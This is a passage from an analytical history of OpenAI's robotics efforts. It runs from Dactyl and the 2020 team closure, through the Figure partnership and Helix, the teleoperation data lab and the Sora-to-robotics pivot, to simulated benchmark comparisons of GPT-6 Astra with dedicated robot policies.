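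OpenAI had been open about the division of labour. Its post named Kociemba's algorithm in the description of the method, and a footnote explained that the team had concentrated on perception and dexterity because these were still difficult for machines. Brockman also said the company was contacting news outlets to correct mistakes. But the Washington Post's headline described the hand as learning to solve the cube "on its own", and OpenAI was partly responsible for that. Liang and Kurenkov pointed out in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the company tended to brief journalists before most researchers had seen the work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

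The sensors were a better reason to complain than the word "solving", which was ambiguous and set off a partly pedantic argument. OpenAI's post gives the 60% and 20% success rates without explaining that they came from a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. It presents the sensor cube as a step towards a regular one, so a reader would assume that the rates applied to the regular cube. With cameras alone, the hand completed none of the ten full scrambles. Akkaya and colleagues reported this plainly in the paper, but far fewer people would have read the paper than the post.

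OpenAI presented the cube as a step towards general-purpose robots. But Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who had commented on drafts of the work, told Wired that the approach probably would not produce them because it needed so much training. ADR automated the choice of ranges, but each new object would still need its own simulation, reward and test rig.

### The closure and Zaremba's reasons

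OpenAI closed the team in October 2020 without announcing it. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, disclosed the closure in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview that Lukas Biewald (2021) released on his podcast, Gradient Dissent, on June 3, 2021. Asked why he had chosen to work on robotics, Zaremba said he had disbanded the robotics team. VentureBeat reported the remark in July.

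Zaremba's main reason for the closure was a lack of data. OpenAI's methods worked extremely well where data was plentiful, and in robotics it was not. The team had generated 13,000 years of experience, but all of it concerned one hand and one cube. Language models could learn from much broader data. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a few months before the closure, first learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and this pre-training left it able to attempt many tasks. Zaremba estimated that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" than the team's original plan of self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but robotics had no body of data comparable to that text.

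The other reasons followed from OpenAI's goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zaremba had come to think that the robotics approach lacked some of the components AGI would need. Robotics also had several unsolved problems, and OpenAI preferred fields with one or two. Zaremba still believed in the team's direction and said that a robotics company would probably have carried on. The decision had been hard, but he thought it was best for OpenAI. In 2016 the founders had valued robotics as a test for general learning algorithms, but by 2020 text was a better test.

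This explanation is credible because Zaremba was closing his own team and had little reason to exaggerate the case against it, but it may be incomplete. VentureBeat (2021), in a commentary that July, also saw commercial motives in the move towards language and media generation, which Zaremba did not give as a reason for the closure. The commentary linked the decision to a wider debate over whether simulation is enough to train capable robots or they need real-world data.

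Later work on in-hand manipulation supports Zaremba's confidence in the method. Nvidia's *DeXtreme* (2022) credits OpenAI with the first demonstration of its kind. It reports agile manipulation after training in simulation, using a hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, three ordinary cameras and far less computing power. But in-hand manipulation was still a specialist skill, and improving it would not have answered Zaremba's objection that the approach lacked components needed for AGI.

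Zaremba described two developments that could revive robotics research. Someone might find a natural way to collect a great deal of robot data, or video models might become as powerful as text models already were. He said a model that really understood video would be much easier to train for manipulation. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, took this to mean that OpenAI might return to robotics. Zaremba also cautioned that video needs orders of magnitude more computing power than text, and that a model that large would be hard to run in real time. OpenAI's plan at the start of 2026 to build robot policies on Sora closely resembled the video approach he had described.

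For anyone starting a robotics company in 2021, however, Zaremba recommended collecting data. He would pick a task with a large market and movements that were not too complicated, hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples and train a model to imitate them. He thought researchers were so excited about reinforcement learning that they neglected this simpler method. The method was nearly the opposite of Dactyl's, which used no human demonstrations, and close to what OpenAI's second team did when it set up a data-collection laboratory.

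## Backing other companies' robots: 1X and Figure, 2023 to 2025

After closing its first robotics team, OpenAI returned to robotics by backing companies that built their own robots. Altman explained why in a podcast with Bill Gates in early 2024, quoted in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024). "We started robots too early," Altman said. He said bad simulators and breaking tendons had distracted the company from its other work, and it had come to think that it needed "intelligence and cognition" first and could adapt them to a body later. Zaremba had mainly blamed a lack of data, but Altman put more weight on the difficulty of running the machines, which a partner could take over.

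### Money for 1X

The first of these companies was 1X Technologies, a Norwegian robot maker previously called Halodi Robotics. On March 23, 2023, 1X (2023) announced that it had raised $23.5 million. The OpenAI Startup Fund, managed by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, led the round, and Tiger Global and several Norwegian investors joined it. 1X planned to use the money to develop NEO, a two-legged android, and to make more of EVE, the wheeled android it already sold. Its chief executive, Bernt Øyvind Børnich, said that deploying EVE gave 1X an unusual understanding of the problems roboticists had yet to address, and that androids had to "experience our world" to work in it.

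The announcement calls OpenAI a partner but mentions no OpenAI model for the robots. 1X also had its own AI expertise. Contrary Research dates the company's turn to modern AI to 2022, when it hired Eric Jang, a former Google Brain researcher. In January 2024, 1X closed a $100 million round with EQT Ventures among the investors, according to Goodwin (2024), the law firm that advised it. On the public evidence, OpenAI gave 1X money and a well-known name, and 1X did its own AI work.

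### The agreement with Figure

OpenAI's deal with Figure, a 21-month-old Californian start-up with 80 employees, went further. On February 29, 2024, Figure announced that it had raised $675 million at a $2.6 billion valuation and had agreed with OpenAI to develop AI models for humanoid robots (Figure, 2024). Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, said in the announcement that OpenAI had "always planned to come back to robotics".

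OpenAI was putting in $5 million, less than 1% of the round, according to a list of commitments that Gurman and Tan (2024) published in *Jeff Bezos and Nvidia join OpenAI and Microsoft* a few days before the deal closed. Bezos and Parkway Venture Capital were putting in $100 million each, Microsoft $95 million, Align Ventures $90 million, and Nvidia and an Amazon-affiliated fund $50 million each. These figures came from unnamed sources and could still have changed, but probably not by enough to make OpenAI a major shareholder.

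OpenAI played a larger part in the deal than the small sum suggests. It had once considered buying Figure, and it initially led the round with Microsoft. Gurman and Tan write that the two companies' involvement helped attract the other investors, and Figure raised $175 million more than it first sought.

OpenAI was to contribute mainly its models. Under the agreement, the companies would combine OpenAI's research with Figure's knowledge of robot hardware and software so that the robots could better "process and reason from language". O'Brien expected OpenAI to build specialized models for Figure, probably from its GPT language models, its image generator DALL-E and Sora. The companies did not disclose the financial terms or explain in the announcement how they would share data from the robots.

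### The March 2024 demonstration

About two weeks later, Figure released a video of its robot Figure 01 standing at a table and talking with a person. When the person wanted something to eat, the robot handed over an apple, saying this was the only edible thing it could offer from the table. It also picked up trash and put a cup and plate in a drying rack. According to VentureBeat, Adcock said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely and that the video was one continuous shot at normal speed.

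The robot's cameras sent images to a vision-language model that OpenAI had trained, a type of model that takes in both images and text. The model interpreted the scene, produced the robot's side of the conversation and chose its actions. To respond to a request for food, it had to recognize objects on the table such as plates and an apple, identify the apple as food, and choose to hand it over.

Figure's own neural networks then moved the hands. According to Figure's description, quoted in TechRadar's *Forget Sora, this is the AI video that will blow your mind*, the networks took in camera images 10 times a second and put out a set of 24 values 200 times a second, or 20 sets for every new image. The values set the positions of the wrists and the angles of the finger joints. A third layer, a whole-body controller, kept the robot balanced.

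This is close to SayCan's split between a language model and learned skills. OpenAI's model did not control how the fingers closed around the apple, but it could process images of the table directly, which was its main advance on SayCan's planner.

The division also made OpenAI's part easy to replace. Babi (2024) pointed this out almost at once, in a March 14 Telegram post that reproduced Figure's description of the three layers. Babi wrote that the architecture was the impressive part and that any other model could replace OpenAI's.

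A single video shows what the robot could do on a good run, but not how often it succeeded. OpenAI's contribution is also partly unclear, because VentureBeat could not establish whether the model was a version of GPT-4, a copy with extra training for the robot, or something new. If it was ordinary GPT-4, OpenAI had supplied Figure with little that other customers could not buy.

### Adcock's reasons for leaving

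The partnership lasted less than a year. On February 4, 2025, Adcock announced on X that Figure was leaving the agreement. In the post, which ForkLog reproduces, he said Figure had made a "major breakthrough" in robot AI, "built entirely in-house", and would show the result within 30 days. At the time, Figure's second robot, Figure 02, was using OpenAI's models for speech and vision.

Adcock's first argument, quoted in The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025), was that a company has to "vertically integrate" robot AI for it to work at scale in the real world. That means developing the model and the machine together in-house. Adcock said Figure could not outsource its AI for the same reason that it could not outsource its hardware.

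Two days later, Adcock made a second argument, writing that language models were getting "smarter yet more commoditized" and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle" for Figure. The harder part was designing models that could control a robot at a high rate.

Adcock gave a more personal and more commercial explanation in a 2026 interview with Sourcery, *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. He said that Figure's own staff had been "running circles around OpenAI" at training models and testing them on robots, and that OpenAI had become interested in robotics while watching Figure. He also objected to depending on a vendor, because Figure might be unable to understand or repair a fault in the vendor's code.

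Figure had reason to worry about competition, since OpenAI had begun rebuilding its own robotics team in 2024, while the partnership was still running. When the companies split, The Decoder suggested that the timing might not be a coincidence. A company in Figure's position would have had reason to leave even if OpenAI's models had been excellent.

All of these reasons come from Adcock, who was promoting a new product and has overstated Figure's progress before. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that BMW described Figure's work at its factory far more modestly than Adcock had that February. BMW said a single robot was doing one limited chore during production hours. Adcock's remark about running circles around OpenAI therefore needs evidence beyond his word, and Figure has not published a test of its models against OpenAI's.

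The first two arguments are also partly in tension. Companies usually buy commodities from others, so if language models had become a commodity, Figure had a reason to keep buying them and spend its effort elsewhere. The design of Figure's replacement largely resolves this tension.

### How Helix worked

Figure released that replacement shortly afterwards. Figure's *Helix* describes a VLA that controls a humanoid's whole upper body, including its head, torso, wrists and individual fingers. The model has two parts, which run at different speeds on two processors inside the robot.

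The larger part, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Seven to nine times a second it takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction, and condenses them into a list of numbers called a latent vector. The smaller part, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It reads the latest vector along with fresh images and joint positions, and sends out 35 movement values 200 times a second. In symbols,

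$$z = S_2(o_{t-\delta},\ \ell), \qquad u_t = S_1(o_t,\ z)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses now, $\ell$ is the instruction, $z$ is the vector and $u_t$ is the movement command. The delay $\delta$ is there because System 2 is slow. By the time it has finished with an image, the hand has moved, and System 1 issues between 22 and 29 commands before the next vector arrives. Figure built a matching delay into the training, so that System 1 learned to act on slightly old guidance and correct for it with its own newer images.

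The training data were about 500 hours of teleoperation from several robots and operators. Another vision-language model watched each clip and wrote the instruction that would have produced the movement. Helix then learned to reproduce the operators' movements, and Figure trained both parts together. If $L$ is the error between Helix's command and the operator's, the correction to System 2's weights $\theta_2$ follows from the chain rule:

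$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t}\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_2}$$

During training, an error in a finger's movement changes how the large model interprets the scene. If the hand keeps closing beside a glass, for example, System 2 can learn to put more precise information about the glass into the vector.

This is the best technical support for Adcock's argument about integration. Calculating the last term of the equation requires access to the large model's internals, which a customer who sends images to a supplier's server and gets text back does not have. OpenAI could have shared its weights or run the joint training itself, but either would have needed a much closer partnership than the 2024 demonstration did.

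"Built entirely in-house" was nevertheless an exaggeration. System 2 began as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and Figure still relied on the outsiders who had trained it on internet data for the model's general knowledge of images and language. Figure had switched to a model that it could alter and run on its own hardware without telling a possible competitor what it was doing.

| | March 2024 demonstration | Helix, early 2025 |
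|---|---|---|
| Understanding images and language | OpenAI's vision-language model, version undisclosed | Open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, 7–9 updates a second |
| What it passes on | A high-level plan | A vector of numbers |
| Hand movements | Figure's policies, 24 values, 200 times a second | Figure's 80-million-parameter policy, 35 values, 200 times a second |
| Other upper-body movement | Separate whole-body controller for balance | The same policy also directs the head and torso |

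Both systems had the same movement rate, so Figure had solved that part of "high rate robot control" while it was still working with OpenAI. Helix's improvements were that one network controlled more of the body and that the two parts worked together more closely.

Figure reports that the robots picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data. Two robots running identical weights put away groceries together, passing items to each other. Asked to pick up "the desert item", a robot chose a toy cactus, which takes the same sort of general knowledge that OpenAI's model had supplied for the apple. But Figure gave no success rates for these tests, and its examples show robots carrying out commands, with no conversation like the one in the 2024 video. Helix therefore shows that Figure could replace OpenAI's model for choosing and handling objects, but not that a 7-billion-parameter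 model could talk as well.

### What the split says about OpenAI's position

OpenAI was the weaker partner because Figure's robots produced the experience that both companies needed. 宋 argues that a model company can supply language and vision, but that knowledge of how a robot moves and where it fails comes from the hardware side. The partners then have to agree on who collects the data and how to use it in the next round of training. Figure could shorten that process by owning the model.

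Figure's later work at BMW is an example. Adcock told Sourcery that a small batch of robots had run there every day for six months in 2025, and that Figure afterwards reworked its whole approach to software and AI. The result was Helix 2. If OpenAI had still been supplying the model, it would have had to learn about the failures at BMW through Figure, and Figure would have had to trust OpenAI with that information. Any model company that relies on other companies' robots would face the same problem, which helps explain why OpenAI went on to collect its own robot data.

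Figure's ability to replace OpenAI's model is weaker evidence about general-purpose models as such. In 2024 the model identified the apple and Figure's system did the grasping, so a competent open-weight model could do enough of the same job. A supplier is much harder to replace if its model also controls the robot's movements, as Astra does in direct control, and the Figure partnership never tested a model that could do that. Adcock's description of language models as the smallest piece of the puzzle was fair for Figure's robots at the time, but it cannot be applied to models released 19 months later.

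Adcock's point about speed has held up better. Helix sends 200 commands a second, while Astra pauses for seconds between movements. A humanoid that is catching its balance or holding a slipping glass needs something faster than Astra, whether a simple controller or a learned policy. This is a reason to put a fast layer close to the motors, but OpenAI could build that layer too, and the need for it does not show that a robot company must train the large model above it.

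Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports Figure's September 2026 results for Helix 2.5, which completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained. That is a much harder test than a tidy table, and the result is respectable, though nobody outside Figure has checked its home demonstrations. Without a trial of Astra in the same homes and on the same robot, this result cannot show whether Figure was right to give up on outside models in general or only on those available in early 2025.

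## The second robotics team, from rebuilding to October 2026

OpenAI began rebuilding its own robotics team almost a year before Figure ended their partnership. Sources date the new team to 2024, January 2025 or May 31, 2026, because they refer to different events.

### Three starting dates

On May 30, 2024, Forbes reported that OpenAI was hiring research engineers for a robotics team. A source told Forbes that the group had existed for only about two months, according to a partial copy of the article on OODA Loop, so it started around late March 2024, a few weeks after the Figure deal. OpenAI later confirmed that it had begun hiring. Several members of the team that closed in 2020 still worked at the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024).

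This first group was supposed to make models for robots that other companies built. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, quotes a job listing for someone to train models that would "unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots". The plan was the same as OpenAI's arrangement with Figure, but with more staff and potentially more customers.

OpenAI returned to hardware in January 2025. On January 10, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined two months earlier, advertised the company's "FIRST Robotics hardware roles", as quoted by ForkLog. OpenAI wanted an engineer for sensors, another for motors and gears, and a manager to set up a laboratory. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* contrasts these jobs with the previous year's research hiring. VentureBeat's *OpenAI has begun building out its robotics team* noted that OpenAI might compete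 with Figure. Figure announced 25 days after the advertisement that it was leaving its collaboration with OpenAI.

On May 31, 2026, Altman publicly announced OpenAI Robotics and invited applications.

| Date | What began | Time until November 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About late March 2024 | A research group making models for other companies' robots | About 31 months |
| January 10, 2025 | Hiring for OpenAI's own robot hardware | 22 months |
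| May 31, 2026 | The public name and recruiting drive | 166 days |

The 2024 date is the best answer to when the team began, so the work had lasted almost six times the 166-day figure.

### The San Francisco data laboratory

OpenAI opened a robotics lab in San Francisco in February 2025, the month Figure left, without announcing it. Business Insider reported on the lab in January 2026 after speaking with insiders. By then the lab had more than quadrupled in size and employed about 100 data collectors, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. It shared a building with OpenAI's finance staff. OpenAI declined to comment.

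The collectors worked in three shifts, and Gizmochina reports that the laboratory ran 24 hours a day with at least a dozen robotics engineers. According to 凤凰网, the collectors used 3D-printed controllers called GELLO to steer Franka robot arms, which are common in research laboratories. They started with simple tasks, such as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and moved on to harder ones, including folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. The laboratory also had a machine resembling a humanoid, but most of the data came from the arms. OpenAI planned a second laboratory in Richmond, California.

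OpenAI's job listings support the insiders' account. One listing, *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, was for someone to run the company's robot stations and "a large managed workforce", and to extend the operation to more sites. The workforce came through a services partner, so many of the collectors were probably contractors. This may be one reason the robotics team's size is hard to determine, since a count that included the collectors could be several times larger than one that left them out.

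### Turning an operator's movements into training data

A GELLO controller is a small copy of the robot arm, with its joints in the same arrangement. Recording a demonstration with one goes roughly like this:

1. The operator moves the copy by hand. Sensors in its joints measure the angles, and the full-size arm's controller drives its own joints to match. The software does not need inverse kinematics, because each joint on the copy corresponds to one on the arm.
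2. Many times a second, a computer stores the camera images, the arm's actual joint angles and the operator's command.
3. Someone attaches an instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", and removes recordings that went wrong.
4. Engineers train a policy to give the same commands in the same situations.

In its simplest form, the training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the policy's commands differ least from the operator's:

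$$\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at moment $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_t$ is the operator's command. This standard method is called behaviour cloning, and OpenAI's version may differ. One weakness is that a small error can move the arm into a position that no operator recorded, where the policy has no example to imitate. Collectors therefore need to record recoveries from mistakes as well as clean attempts.

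The method is slow because each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot. If 100 collectors worked in three equal shifts, about 33 at a time, and each steered one arm without a break, the laboratory would record about 800 hours a day. Dactyl's simulator produced about two years of experience every hour, an amount the laboratory would need three weeks to record.

Actual output must have been lower, because someone has to crumple the shirt again or take the bread out of the toaster after each attempt, and arms break down and cameras drift out of alignment. In its *Operations Program Manager* listing, OpenAI asked for someone to track downtime, cycle time, operator productivity and data quality, preferably with a background in manufacturing. The robot data used to train RT-2, which Google had originally collected for an earlier model, RT-1, amount to fewer than 30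 demonstrations per robot per working day, if all 13 robots ran throughout the 17 months.

More hours of recordings do not help much if they are all alike. A policy that has seen one toaster a thousand times may still fail with another, and, as 宋 points out, experience with one robot hand may not carry over to a different hand. This was awkward for OpenAI, which was recording robot arms but aimed to build a humanoid.

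The laboratory was still large by the standards of the field. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, as much as OpenAI's laboratory would have recorded in two and a half days at a quarter of its theoretical maximum. It is therefore unlikely that OpenAI changed its plans in 2026 because it had less robot data than its competitors. A better explanation is that even this much data covered too few objects, places and movements for a general-purpose robot.

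The team was also looking for other sources of data. *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) lists a September 2025 opening for an engineer to build virtual training environments. OpenAI later advertised for another engineer, in *Simulation Realism Engineer*, to narrow the gap between simulated and real physics, sensors and images. Both jobs continued the approach of the Dactyl years. Video offered much more variety than simulation or teleoperation, and OpenAI already had a research group working on it.

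### World simulation under Aditya Ramesh

Aditya Ramesh was the first author of the 2021 paper behind DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and later worked on Sora. In May 2026, Altman wrote that Ramesh's research on world simulation had evolved into the robotics team over the previous year. That account is hard to reconcile with the robotics hiring in 2024. Probably the existing robotics group and Ramesh's researchers came together during 2025 or early 2026, and Altman described only how the research side developed.

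Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* defines a world model as one that predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards a world model from the beginning. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which lists Ramesh among its authors, explains how Sora was trained. Software compresses each video, cuts it into patches that each cover a small area for a short time, and adds random noise to them. The model learns to recover the clean patches. To do this well across a whole clip, it has to learn some regularities of the world, for example that a dog is still there after someone walks in front of it.

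The 2024 model, Sora, had learned a fair number of these regularities. It could sometimes show a painter's brush strokes staying on the canvas. When a prompt mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora could generate the game's world and control the player "with a basic policy", a small hint that a video model might choose actions as well as show their results. But it got the physics of breaking glass wrong, and food did not always change when someone bit into it.

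Sora 2 followed on September 30, 2025. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, the team used basketball to explain the improvement. Earlier video models tended to show the result the user requested even when it was unrealistic, so a missed shot might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball bounced off the backboard. The team wrote that in a useful simulator "you must be able to model failure, not just success". This is especially important for robots, because a policy trained in a simulator where every missed grasp worked would never learn to grasp properly.

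Less than six months later, on March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. The app went offline on April 26, and the service that let other developers use the model was due to close on September 24. Sora was a poor business, though estimates of its cost vary widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives a loss of roughly $1 million a day, while Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Redirects Sora's Video Tech Toward World-Simulation for Robotics* (2026) gives about $15 million a day for running the model at its peak, against $2.1 million in app revenue over its lifetime.

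The Sora researchers stayed, and a spokesperson told Engadget that they would continue their world simulation research "to advance robotics" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Bill Peebles, who led the team, described the work as "learning to simulate arbitrary environments at high fidelity" and called the ultimate prize "automating the physical economy". The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that Ramesh's programme then absorbed the team.

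Whether the researchers kept enough computing power is less clear. Before the closure, the Sora team had proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the company rejected the proposal because of the cost and gave Sora's processors to a new general model, code-named Spud. OpenAI may still have been willing to pay for a large video model for robots. If not, the robotics team was relying on a type of model that the company had stopped improving, several months before Astra's release.

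### From predicted video to a robot's movements

OpenAI has given only the outline of its plan, which was to build robot AI on models such as Sora. The only other detail comes from 宋, who says, without naming a source, that the team meant to distil the video model into a robot policy. Distillation means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of another, usually larger network. The steps below are a common way to do this, but OpenAI's method may have differed.

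**1. Learn how scenes change.** The video model trains on a vast number of clips until it can continue one from its opening frames $o_{\le t}$ and a description $\ell$:

$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+k} \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

Shown a slice of bread beside a toaster, it can generate a plausible video of an arm putting the bread in.

**2. Connect the images to commands.** An ordinary video does not record which joint turned or by how much. Teleoperation records both the images and the commands, so engineers can use it to train the model further, until its prediction depends on the robot's action $a_t$:

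$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_t)$$

The model can now predict what will happen if the gripper moves two centimetres to the left. Stanford HAI calls data with actions attached the scarcest input for world models. The San Francisco laboratory produced such data, which suggests that its work and Ramesh's research were parts of one plan. Video would cover a wider range of situations than the laboratory could record, but it lacks commands, which the laboratory would supply.

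**3. Find actions that work.** The model can generate a video of the task going well, and a second network can then work out the command that would lead from each frame to the next, $a_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1})$. Alternatively, a policy can practise by trial and error inside the generated world, much as Dactyl did in MuJoCo.

**4. Distil the result into a policy.** A smaller network learns to produce the actions found in step 3 directly from camera images. Without this network, the robot would have to wait for a new video before each movement, and Sora took minutes to generate a clip of at most 25 seconds.

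**5. Test on a real robot.** The failures become new data for step 2.

Direct control by Astra would remove steps 2 to 4, in which engineers turn a model's general knowledge into a separate robot policy. Astra would replace the video model in step 1 and output target positions itself. The robot would still need its controller and harness, and step 5 would still be necessary.

Skipping the middle steps saves a lot of work, since they need the teleoperation data and an extra round of training for each new kind of robot. But step 4 would also have given the robot a small, fast policy. Astra has no equivalent, which is why it pauses between movements. OpenAI might also train its general models on the laboratory's recordings. It would then still be teaching a model to connect images with commands, but as part of a much bigger training run.

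World simulation could remain useful even if Astra's successors control the robots. In July 2026 the company World Labs published *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies*, which combines environments generated by world models with conventional robot simulation. OpenAI could use Ramesh's research in the same way, to test a general-purpose model in thousands of generated kitchens before risking damage in a real one.

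### Infrastructure first, personal robots later

In his May 31 post, Altman set two aims for the team. In the short term, OpenAI would make robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and in the long term it imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". OpenAI repeated both aims in a job listing, *Firmware Engineer, Robotics*.

In *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, Ticong considers the infrastructure aim more grounded than those of the companies racing to build humanoids. That is fair, because a robot working beside a trained electrician or builder has someone to help when it gets stuck, and its owner can afford a higher price than a household can. But the laboratory's known tasks, laundry and making toast, were more relevant to the personal robot. They may have been exercises in general dexterity, or the infrastructure aim may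 have come later. The Decoder was unsure what OpenAI hoped to gain and suggested that the real purpose might be training data and new kinds of AI model.

Business Insider counted 11 robotics openings at OpenAI in May and 27 in September, some with base salaries as high as $500,000, 凤凰网 reports. 宋 gives 19 openings for the day of Altman's post, so Business Insider may have done its first count earlier that month. The jobs covered machine learning, robot control, electronics, motors, firmware and data collection, so OpenAI was still hiring people to build both hardware and models in September.

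In the firmware listing, OpenAI wrote that its progress rested on "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research". In co-design, the people who build a hand and the people who train the model that controls it make their decisions together. A researcher might ask for another sensor in the fingertip, or an engineer might simplify a joint because the policy hardly uses it. The November reorganization put these two groups in different divisions, so OpenAI gave up a practice it had recently described as a foundation of the work. This matters less than it would have under the Sora plan if Astra can adapt to whatever body it is given.

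### What OpenAI published

The two Sora publications are the main public record of the research behind the second team. Both are about video, and neither includes a test on a robot. OpenAI left the model's design out of the 2024 report. The company also published Altman's post and the job listings, but the public learned of the laboratory only because insiders talked to a reporter. In Simonian's painting demonstration in September 2026, Astra controlled the robot arm, rather than a policy built on Sora.

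The detailed histories of the team that 凤凰网 and 宋 wrote after the reorganization mention no paper, data set or success rate from it. OpenAI also did not release the number of hours that the collectors recorded or any policy that the team trained on them. The first team had published even its worst results, including the failed camera-only attempts at the Rubik's Cube. Without such figures for the Sora route, people outside OpenAI cannot tell whether Astra beat a working alternative or replaced one that had never moved a robot.

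## GPT-6 Astra against dedicated robot models in simulation

OpenAI's second robotics team published no success rates, but outside researchers have run thousands of simulated trials of Astra. The best-known results come from *Astranomy* (October 2026), a study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at Nvidia Research that Fortune cited when it reported the reorganization.

### Nvidia's study on RoboLab-120

The Nvidia researchers used RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks for policies that should be able to handle many different jobs. The simulated robot was a DROID, a common research set-up with a single arm. Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026) gives Astra's results and those of several dedicated robot models:

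| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Astra, agent run in Codex | 74.8% |
| Astra, direct action generation | 66.3% |
| Lakeside, the best dedicated model on the leaderboard | 51.0% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% |

The last four figures come from Runway, which makes Praxis-1. Techkoll warns that they measure different configurations from Nvidia's and are not directly comparable.

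Direct action generation is a form of direct control in which each of Astra's answers becomes the robot's next movement. In the agent run, Codex managed one long conversation with Astra, so the model could use what it had seen and tried earlier in the attempt. The agent run used about 190 times as many tokens per attempt as direct action generation and had about a quarter fewer failures.

Without the Codex session, Astra still led Lakeside by 15.3 points, nearly two-thirds of its full 23.8-point lead. This supports OpenAI's view that the general-purpose model itself has become good at controlling robots, but Astra's lead was much smaller on a broader benchmark.

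### The 42 tasks of RoboDojo

The full RoboDojo benchmark has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each task, for 2,100 attempts in all. Some of these researchers are also on the team that created the benchmark.

On each turn, Astra received three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also received the positions of both grippers, the joint angles and how far the last movement had missed its target. A written description explained the task and its scoring, but not which movements to make. Astra replied with target coordinates for one or both grippers, and ordinary planning software worked out how to move the joints. The harness kept all the text from the attempt but only the two most recent sets of images, and it supplied no depth measurements or object positions.

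Astra completed 22.5% of the tasks, more than any of the 40 dedicated policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those was DM0.5, with 19.3%. The leaderboard average gives five categories equal weight:

| Category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
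| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five categories. Astra's overall lead depends on the open-ended tasks, where the robot must work out what to do from words or pictures. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%.

The differences on single tasks were even larger. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no dedicated policy exceeded 4.7%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best dedicated policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which another policy did 59.3% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while the best dedicated policy succeeded 90% of the time.

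Zhang and colleagues conclude that Astra is strong where a task depends on meaning and weak where it needs precision, quick reactions or coordination between two arms. In the failures they describe, Astra missed an object on a moving conveyor, failed to pass something from one hand to the other, and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. One exception was pushing a T-shaped block into place, which involves little language. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts, while every dedicated policy succeeded in less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Astra lacks physical common sense, but they could not rule out poor perception or a poor interface as the cause of its failures.

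GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same interface and number of attempts. The planning software therefore cannot explain Astra's result, and not all large language models have this ability. This may be the study's most important comparison for OpenAI's decision. Changing the model raised the success rate from below 1% to 22%, so it is reasonable to expect more from the next model, although a single jump does not establish a trend.

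A smaller experiment tested whether Astra could correct itself. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up arrangements that Astra could already solve and interfered with the images or the movements. Astra still solved all eight when they turned the images upside down, four when they reversed the coordinate axes, and three when they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. In one of the reversed-axis successes, Astra noted that it had forward and back the wrong way round. Eight attempts per condition are too few to say which kind of interference was worst.

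### What a better harness added

Some of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found came from their harness. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started from the same software and made changes one after another, keeping those that helped. To save money, they used 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. The scores below give partial credit, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Harness | Score (0–100) | Success rate |
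|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Codex session that keeps every image | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Movements stop after 20 control steps | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Readings from the robot's grippers | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Depth estimated from the camera images | 42.4 | 35.4% |
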